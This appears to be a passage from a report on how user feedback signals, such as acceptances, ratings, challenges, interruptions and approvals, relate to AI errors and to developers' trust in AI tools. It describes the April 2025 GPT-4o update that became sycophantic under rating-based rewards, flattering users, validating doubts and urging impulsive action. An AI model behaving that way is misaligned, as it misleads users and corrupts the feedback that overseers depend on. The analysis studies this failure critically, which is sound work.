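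Rewarding acceptance can bias a system toward short suggestions even when all of its suggestions are correct. If each of seven lines has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the first line alone has a 90% chance and all seven together have a 48% chance. To look for this bias, Mozannar and colleagues cut correct solutions to 164 programming problems off at every possible length and used a model that predicts acceptance to score the pieces. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the top-scoring piece came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of this preference could come from the data, because the model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short. Cursor's adjustment for length may be meant to counter this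 kind of bias.

The simple reward scores each suggestion separately, so a buggy suggestion would keep its reward of 0.75 even if the programmer found the bug days later and began to reject more suggestions. Frequent updates also make the programmer's task harder. Bansal and colleagues found that an update can hurt a team by changing which errors the AI makes. Cursor's users work with a model that may change several times a day. If each change is small, users may be able to keep up, but Cursor does not report how their habits changed.

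### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants receive fewer clear responses than code editors, so their developers often rely on ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while training an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

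OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The added reward may have mattered because it reduced the weight of the others. OpenAI scores each training response on several things, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and combines the scores. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.66. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering one does, 0.75 to 0.70.

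OpenAI's explanation is similar but tentative. OpenAI is certain that the update included the new reward and that the released model was sycophantic, but it only "believes" that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It doesn't report training the same model without the ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings mattered. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users make it plausible that ratings can make a model sycophantic, but they can't show what caused the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

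The failure of the tests before release is better documented. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated and A/B test results were positive.

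The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on ratings teaches a model to flatter people, the flattery will also look like an improvement in a test based on ratings. A test can only catch this kind of error if it uses information that the reward didn't include, such as checked facts or the judgment of people who are not being flattered.

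OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch even when user data look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It did not promise to stop using ratings. In its second post, OpenAI said they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and says that OpenAI would heavily weight long-term satisfaction. That would help only where users eventually discover that the assistant misled them.

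### How often people question an answer

A developer who wants corrections instead of ratings can look for them in conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often users provide corrections in 98,007 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and similar assistants, that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. A language model classified each user's next message as "accepting", "checking" (asking for evidence or confirmation) or "challenging" (disputing the answer or offering a correction).

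Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply. This is about 22% of the answers followed by any message. The share of all answers must be lower still, because the study leaves out answers that got no reply, such as a wrong deadline given to someone who then closed the window.

These responses were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common for technical help (14%) than for writing (5%). A system that learned from challenges would therefore learn mostly from a minority of conversations and get little feedback about errors in writing.

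People in the experiments followed stated confidence closely, but in these conversations expressions of uncertainty made little difference. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it, compared with accepting it. The study detected uncertainty from words and phrases, which are less precise than a percentage and may be so common that readers ignore them. It also couldn't control for how doubtful the answers really were.

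Biswas and Lin also looked at whether questioning one answer leads users to question the next. Over all conversations, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one than if they had accepted it. Most of that gap came from differences between conversations. Comparisons within the same conversation gave estimates from about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method. If catching an error immediately made people much more careful, the increase within conversations should be larger. However, a user who asks "Are you sure?" may get a good answer and have no reason to stay suspicious.

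The records show only what people wrote, so a user labelled as "accepting" may have looked the answer up without saying so. Biswas and Lin also didn't establish whether the answers users questioned were wrong. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

Users also push back for reasons other than errors. In this study, users were about twice as likely to challenge the assistant, relative to accepting its answer, after it had partly refused a request. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports early results from an Oxford group's analysis of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, in which refusals and disagreement by Claude were correlated with pushback from users. The researchers saw only percentages for broad categories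 and couldn't read the conversations, so they couldn't check who had been right. If a developer penalized every answer that drew an objection, the assistant might learn to stop disagreeing with users, which would bring back the problem with GPT-4o.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Companies can follow the same accounts over many sessions, which few researchers can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent proceed without approval.

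| Users' experience | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% |
| About 750 sessions | Sessions with every action approved automatically | over 40% |
| About 10 sessions | Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% |
| More experienced | Turns in which the user interrupts | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing the next one. If Anthropic is right, trust has become more specific in Lee and See's sense, because users let the agent handle routine steps but monitor the rest. Anthropic also mentions other possibilities. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and some may just be changing a default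 setting they never liked.

The averages could also rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose 80 of 100 new users approve everything automatically in 15% of their sessions and quit before their 750th session, while the other 20 keep using the product and do so in 40% of theirs throughout. The average would rise from 20% to 40% because only the more trusting users stayed. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how the same users behaved early and late.

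Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of errors, so a system that treated every one as a mistake would mislabel some successes. In a sample that Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

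Approvals are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The two kinds of approval would differ greatly in value as training data, because users who reject a plan have usually read it, but users may approve a command just to get on with their work.

Better performance could explain some of the growing reliance. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent improved that much, intervening less was reasonable. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is not an independent check on whether people's reliance was appropriate.

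### Surveys of developers' trust

Surveys measure beliefs that usage records leave out. The largest regular one is run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Respondents' trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (Tech.co, *Survey*), while distrust rose from 31% to 46% (Tech Brew, 2025). Over the same year, the share using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%.

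In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were almost right, but not quite. The survey doesn't show whether such errors made them lose trust, because it doesn't follow the same people from year to year. New users may have been more sceptical than early enthusiasts from the beginning, which would lower average trust without anyone changing their mind. Nearly as many people answered the question about trust as the one about use, where about a fifth said they did not use AI tools, so some of the distrust probably came from people with little experience of them.

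The 2025 survey also introduced a neutral option, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), which complicates the comparison. That change can't easily explain the overall fall, however, because the share of people who expressed neither trust nor distrust shrank from 26% to about 22%.

The 2026 survey seems to show a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. But the new question asked when people trust AI, and gave them these choices:

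| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |

The 87% is the total for the first four answers. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose the first answer in 2026 without having changed their view, so the two surveys can't show whether trust rose or fell. The new question does show that few developers trust AI equally in every situation. Nearly half say their trust depends on being able to check the output, which is sensible if they then check it.

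In a survey by Sonar, which sells code review tools, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to a project, according to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*. These figures are largely compatible, because someone who thinks the code is right 95% of the time doesn't fully trust it but might reasonably skip some checks. Some developers may also skip checks because of the effort involved. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports that 38% find AI-generated code harder to review than their colleagues' code.

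Reliance on agents grew quickly despite these doubts. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who used agents at work every day rose from 14% in its 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Encouragement from employers, better products and a different set of respondents could all have contributed. Our World in Data points out that the annual survey isn't a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it.

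Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes another survey, in which 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. Daily use may have made people more trusting, or people who trusted AI may have used it more, so comparing frequent and occasional users doesn't settle whether experience builds trust.

The developer of a coding product could test this directly, because errors in code often show up when it runs. The developer could record which accepted suggestions later failed a test, tell a randomly chosen half of users about those failures, and compare how often each half checked or rejected suggestions in the following weeks. The same test results would be a better training reward than acceptance, at least for errors the tests can catch.
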